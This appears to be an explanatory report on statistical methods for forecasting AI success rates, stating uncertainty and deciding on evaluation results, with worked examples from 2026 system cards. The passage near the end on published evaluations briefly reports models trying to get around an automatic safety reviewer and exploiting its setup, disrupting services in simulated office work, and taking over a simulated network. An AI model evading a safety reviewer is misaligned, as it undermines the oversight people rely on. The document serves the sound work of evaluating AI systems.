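Giving the large test full weight keeps the forecast near 40% long after the deployment results have made that unlikely, whereas discounting the test lets those results soon outweigh it. The uncertainty in the first column also shrinks, from about 15 points before the rollout to 8 after 20 uses and 4 after 120.

The update assumes that early uses resemble later ones. If the first 20 uses were all hard tasks, 5 successes would be close to the test's 30% success rate on hard tasks, and the forecast for the full mix should hardly move. The company should record the type of each task, update the success rate for each type, and then reweight those rates to match the full mix. If early users also differ from later ones in other ways, for example because they are enthusiasts who write careful prompts, the company needs another shift term between one stage and the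 next.

Deployment records can mislead even when they are accurate. Lin and colleagues warn that a recorded event may not measure the outcome of interest. For example, a company might count a task as successful because nobody complained. If the system failed on 15 of 20 tasks but users reported only nine of those failures, the company would calculate a success rate of 55% instead of 25%. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which sets out what the data measure and which claims they can support. Before release, the contract could specify what counts as a success, which uses to include and who checks the results.

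### Predicting from capability profiles

Reweighting works only for types of task that appeared in the test. A more ambitious method describes tasks by what they require and uses those descriptions to predict success on tasks the system has never attempted.

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, rates the demands of each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that rate no higher on any other scale. For example, Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3.

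The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict whether that language model would answer a given question correctly. The inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these statistical models with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent a question's words as numbers, and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

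The table gives two measures for each predictor. The first is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The second is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates when questions with similar predictions are grouped.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
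|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84, 1.1 points | 0.81, 3.2 points | 0.84, 4.3 points |
| New tasks | 0.81, 2.2 points | 0.74, 4.7 points | 0.79, 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75, 3.7 points | 0.48, 11.4 points | 0.69, 12.1 points |

The demand ratings gave the best predictions on new tasks and benchmarks, and their advantage was largest on the least familiar questions. Some models' results became much harder to predict, including those of the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, for which the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

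The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* reports a prediction accuracy of around 90% on new tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, predicting success every time would be 84% accurate for o1 without distinguishing between any of the questions.

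A company could use the method by rating a sample of its own tasks, predicting the system's chance of success on each and averaging the results. A calibration error of 4 points on new benchmarks suggests the average could be quite accurate. But all 20 benchmarks consist of text questions, and the results may not apply to agents that work for hours with tools and real users, so the forecast would still need a shift term.

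Prunty and colleagues developed the approach further in August 2026. Their model calculates a margin for each capability a task requires, which is the system's ability minus the demand, both on a logarithmic scale. It then combines the margins so that the weakest one counts most. Take a task with two margins, +2 and −1. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, the average margin of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of success. If only the weakest capability matters, the chance is 27%. The setting that Prunty and colleagues chose gives 41%. (All three figures leave out the model's constant term.)

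A test of the method simulated 20 systems with known abilities and estimated those abilities from the simulated answers. The correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84. But the same model generated and analysed the answers, so the test couldn't show whether real tasks combine demands the way the model assumes. Few questions in the collection were very demanding, so predictions for harder work are extrapolations. For workplace tasks, the method still gives only relative suitability scores, so it cannot replace a forecast of the success rate.

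### Checking forecasts afterwards

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. With 20 events forecast at 30%, the share that happen has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a well-calibrated forecaster could see 20% or 40% of them happen.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gives every task the average success rate is well calibrated but cannot say which tasks will succeed. Good proposed a measure in 1952 that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell tasks apart. Under his logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability f to what actually happened receives ln f. The best possible score is zero, and lower scores are worse. If the forecaster believes that the chance of success is p but reports f, the expected score is

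p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The derivative of the expected logarithmic score with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. Forecasters therefore maximize the score they expect by reporting the probability they believe. Anyone who gives an event a probability of zero scores minus infinity if it happens, so the plug-in forecast of no failures after a perfect test risks the worst possible score.

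Suppose that half of a company's tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a log score of −0.69 per task, while one who gives each task's actual chance gets −0.33 on average.

The logarithmic score can also compare forecasts of the company's rollout. Each row gives the probability that a pre-release forecast assigned to the results, with its score in brackets.

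| Forecast | 5 successes in 20 | 33 successes in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the original test score | 0.13% (−6.6) | less than one in a trillion (−28.5) |
| 42%, reweighted but treated as exact | 5.7% (−2.9) | 0.035% (−7.9) |
| 42%, with sampling error and shift | 7.9% (−2.5) | 1.5% (−4.2) |

Reweighting accounts for most of the improvement. Allowing for uncertainty matters little after 20 uses but much more after 120, because a forecast that treats 42% as exact gives almost no probability to a result of 27.5%.

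These 120 uses count as only one test of the shift term, because the same differences between deployment and evaluation affect all of them. The result was about 15 points below the forecast, roughly one standard deviation, so the company has little reason to change its estimate of s. It can add this gap to its record and use it to set s for the next system, provided it wrote down the forecast before the rollout.

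## Stating the uncertainty and deciding on it

After 3 successes in 10 trials, a uniform prior on the success probability p gives the posterior Beta(4, 8). Under this posterior, the expected success rate is 33%, the chance that p exceeds one half is 11%, and the 95% credible interval runs from 11% to 61%. Which of these figures to report depends on what the reader has to decide.

### Which figure serves whom

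A buyer usually needs the expected success rate. If a company pays $20 for each attempt and saves $100 for each success, its average gain per attempt is 100p − 20 dollars, where p is the success rate. This is linear in p, so the expected gain depends only on the mean of p and comes to about $13. The spread of p matters only if something makes the gain nonlinear, such as a right to cancel the contract after a bad first month.

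A safety assessor often has to decide whether a system has passed some threshold. If the policy is to add safeguards when a system succeeds more than half the time, the assessor needs the 11% probability that the true success rate is above 50%. The score of 30% is below the threshold and doesn't show this risk, and the interval includes 50% but doesn't show how much of the probability lies above it. But if harm grows in proportion to the number of successes, the assessor needs the mean, as the buyer does.

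A researcher comparing models needs the interval and the two counts, 3 and 10. The counts can't be recovered from "33%" or "11%" alone, and the researcher needs them to calculate an interval for the difference between this model and another, or to start from a different prior.

### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Let π be the probability that p exceeds the threshold. Taking a precaution when the system is below the threshold wastes an amount C. Failing to take it when the system is above the threshold costs L, over and above what the precaution would have cost. The expected loss from acting is (1 − π)C, and the expected loss from not acting is πL. Acting is better when πL > (1 − π)C, which rearranges to

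π > C / (C + L).

Suppose a needless delay would cost $1 million and a missed danger would cost $19 million. The assessor should delay if π, the probability that the system is above the threshold, exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. With π at 11%, the expected loss is about $0.9 million from delaying and $2.1 million from releasing, so the assessor should delay even though the system is probably below the threshold. If a missed danger would cost only $4 million, the cutoff would be 20% and the assessor should release.

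Few people can put a figure on L, but they may not need to. At π = 11%, acting is right whenever a missed danger is more than about 8 times as bad as a needless precaution, and it is often easier to judge whether L is above 8 than to estimate it. A rule that requires 95% confidence in safety before release amounts to setting L at 19.

The ratio that justifies acting depends on the prior. Under the earlier-model prior, Beta(2, 10), π is only 0.4%, so the ratio has to exceed about 280. Allowing for an unmeasured shift of 10 points between test and deployment raises π under the uniform prior to about 17%, so a ratio of 5 is enough.

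The same formula helps a planner who must commit to one number. Suppose a company hires staff to handle the system's successful outputs, and each percentage point of missing capacity costs nine times as much as a point of idle capacity. The company should add capacity until the probability that p exceeds it falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For Beta(4, 8), that capacity is 51%, well above the mean.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that narrowly passing or failing a threshold can mean little. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks would be notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a separate virology test, new evaluation software raised one older model's score from 0.56 to 0.59 and lowered another's from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful. The score of 0.81 is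 above the threshold by only 0.01, which is less than either change, so it is weak evidence that the model's true average on that task exceeds 0.80.

If missing a danger would do many times as much harm as adding an unnecessary safeguard, a score of 0.79 warrants the same safeguards as 0.81. Anthropic applied protections to a model even though it found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

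### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week trial of 153 novices, 77 of whom had language models as well as the internet. The main measure was completing three tasks that model the core steps of making a virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), and the one-sided p-value was 0.76.

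The ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so they don't establish that language models don't help.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result therefore had a 64% chance if the odds doubled, and about a 95% chance if there was no effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, would lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

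The researchers pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that they help at all. If the logarithm of this multiplier is roughly normally distributed, the interval implies a 13% chance that language models at least double the success rate. Under the decision rule, that chance would justify a precaution if missing a real doubling would be more than about seven times as bad as taking a needless precaution.

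The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than a planned result, because the researchers turned to it after the trial had produced few successes. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more skilled users could do better.

The cell-culture task shows how arbitrary the 0.05 significance threshold can be. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with language models succeeded and 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among participants who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The estimated benefit was almost the same (ratios of 1.25 and 1.28), but only the second result counts as significant.

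### When more trials are worth their cost

Good's 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence" is about why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. He proved that someone who maximises expected utility never lowers it by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces similar arguments to Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

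Let P(e) be the probability of each possible result e, and U(a | e) the expected utility of act a given that result. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all results and can expect at best

max over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e).

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result and expects

Σ P(e) [max over a of U(a | e)].

The expected value of choosing after seeing the result can't be lower than that of choosing before, because you could still choose the same act after every result. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the result, so a free observation is worth something only if it could change the decision.

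Take the assessor who loses $1 million by delaying needlessly and $19 million by missing a danger. Delaying now has an expected loss of $887,000, so even perfect knowledge of p would be worth no more than that. The value of further trials is the amount by which they reduce the expected loss:

| Further trials | Value before their cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $36,000 |
| 5 | $213,000 |
| 10 | $351,000 |
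| Perfect knowledge of p | $887,000 |

One more trial has no value on its own because neither result would change the decision. A success would raise π to 19% and a failure would lower it to 7%, both above the 5% cutoff. But two failures in a row would lower π to 4.6%, just below the cutoff, which would justify release. An assessor who considered trials one at a time would therefore stop testing too early. Ten more trials at $168 each would cost $1,680, a tiny fraction of their value.

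Higher stakes do not always make testing more valuable. If missing a danger is more than about 1,340 times as bad as delaying needlessly, the assessor should delay even after ten more failures in a row, so those ten trials would not change the decision. More trials of the same test also cannot reduce the uncertainty about how deployment differs from that test.

The theorem holds only if the observation is free. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that a free observation takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. Making the observation must also not affect anything that determines how well the available acts turn out. The person must then update by Bayes' theorem and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

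Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary is free to read, but it would spoil the novel, so the reader reasonably prefers to choose without it. Wheeler describes the traditional Bayesian reply, that learning has a hidden downside in such cases. That reply is good practical advice for evaluations, because tests can have hidden downsides too. A cyber test can damage real systems if the model escapes the test environment, and a developer may have to delay a release while the tests run.

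Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is harder to dismiss. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and can only narrow its position to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three are even, so the person has reason to bet on "even" and loses. The reverse happens at even positions. The example depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. An evaluator who records 4 successes in 10 trials knows what the record is, so this problem seldom arises in evaluations.

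Imprecise probabilities are a more practical concern. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, given the plausible existing rules for how such people should decide. Good thought most people's probabilities were imprecise, so his theorem doesn't fully cover them. An evaluator with several defensible priors can calculate the value of more trials under each one.

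The theorem also assumes that the person who learns the result makes the decision. A developer that expects a regulator to block its product after a bad result may prefer not to run the test, even if the test is free and the regulator would benefit from it.

### What published evaluations report

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes the use of statistical methods in AI evaluation as uneven, and publications from 2026 support this. AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the number of attempts, the token budget and the instructions to attack. It also lists the missing defences and limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. But it gives no interval for the 3 successes in 10 attempts. Its chart of average steps completed shades the range from the worst run to the best. This range is easy to mistake for a confidence interval,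 but it tends to widen with more runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

In its May report, AISI again gives 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 without intervals, but it shows the spread of 1,000 bootstrap resamples for its time horizons.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its tests with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It repeatedly warns that error rates on deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that a test without failures does not establish reliability elsewhere.

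The card's own results justify the warning. In simulated office work, the model disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. With that policy, which is the default for users, the rate was 0.3%. The policy may not have caused the increase, but the 0.0% result did not mean that the model never disrupts services.

Another test measured whether models would try to get around an automatic safety reviewer that had blocked an action. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and exploited a weakness in the reviewer's setup in 0.3%, while Astra did neither. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of runs, but a nonzero rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286. If Astra had exactly that many, and they were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of either behavior at about 1%. That bound is clearly below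 Sol's 5% rate of attempts, but it would not show that Astra exploits such weaknesses less often than Sol, at 0.3%.

Anthropic states which model version it used for each group of biological tests, which matters because some scores come from an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It set its thresholds for notable results in advance and gives bootstrap intervals for some tests. In one test, the model met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens, while even the lower level of concern required it to do so for all ten. Anthropic warns that this test may be a poor guide to whether the designs would work in a laboratory. An interval around 1 in 10 would not account for that limitation.

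A short report of the result on The Last Ones can include the counts, an interval, the test conditions and the limits on its use:

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate on this task. AISI had told it to attack and given it network access and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders, and the model was still improving as it neared the token limit. The result therefore shows that the model can take over some weakly defended networks, but not how often it would succeed against real companies.
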